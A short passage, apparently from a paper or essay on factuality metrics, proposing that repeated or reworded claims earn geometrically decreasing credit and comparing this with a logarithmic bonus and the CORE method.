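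A designer can also reduce the credit for each claim that overlaps with an earlier one. Suppose the first statement of a fact earns 1 point, a rewording earns 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Six different facts earn 6 points, while three facts each stated twice earn 4.5, and no fact can earn more than 2. The logarithmic bonus that Chen and colleagues used would give the same credit in both cases, because it depends only on the total number of supported claims.

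This would reduce the benefit of repetition without penalizing a short summary at the end of an answer. Like CORE, it would handle unrecognized rewordings and off-topic facts poorly.
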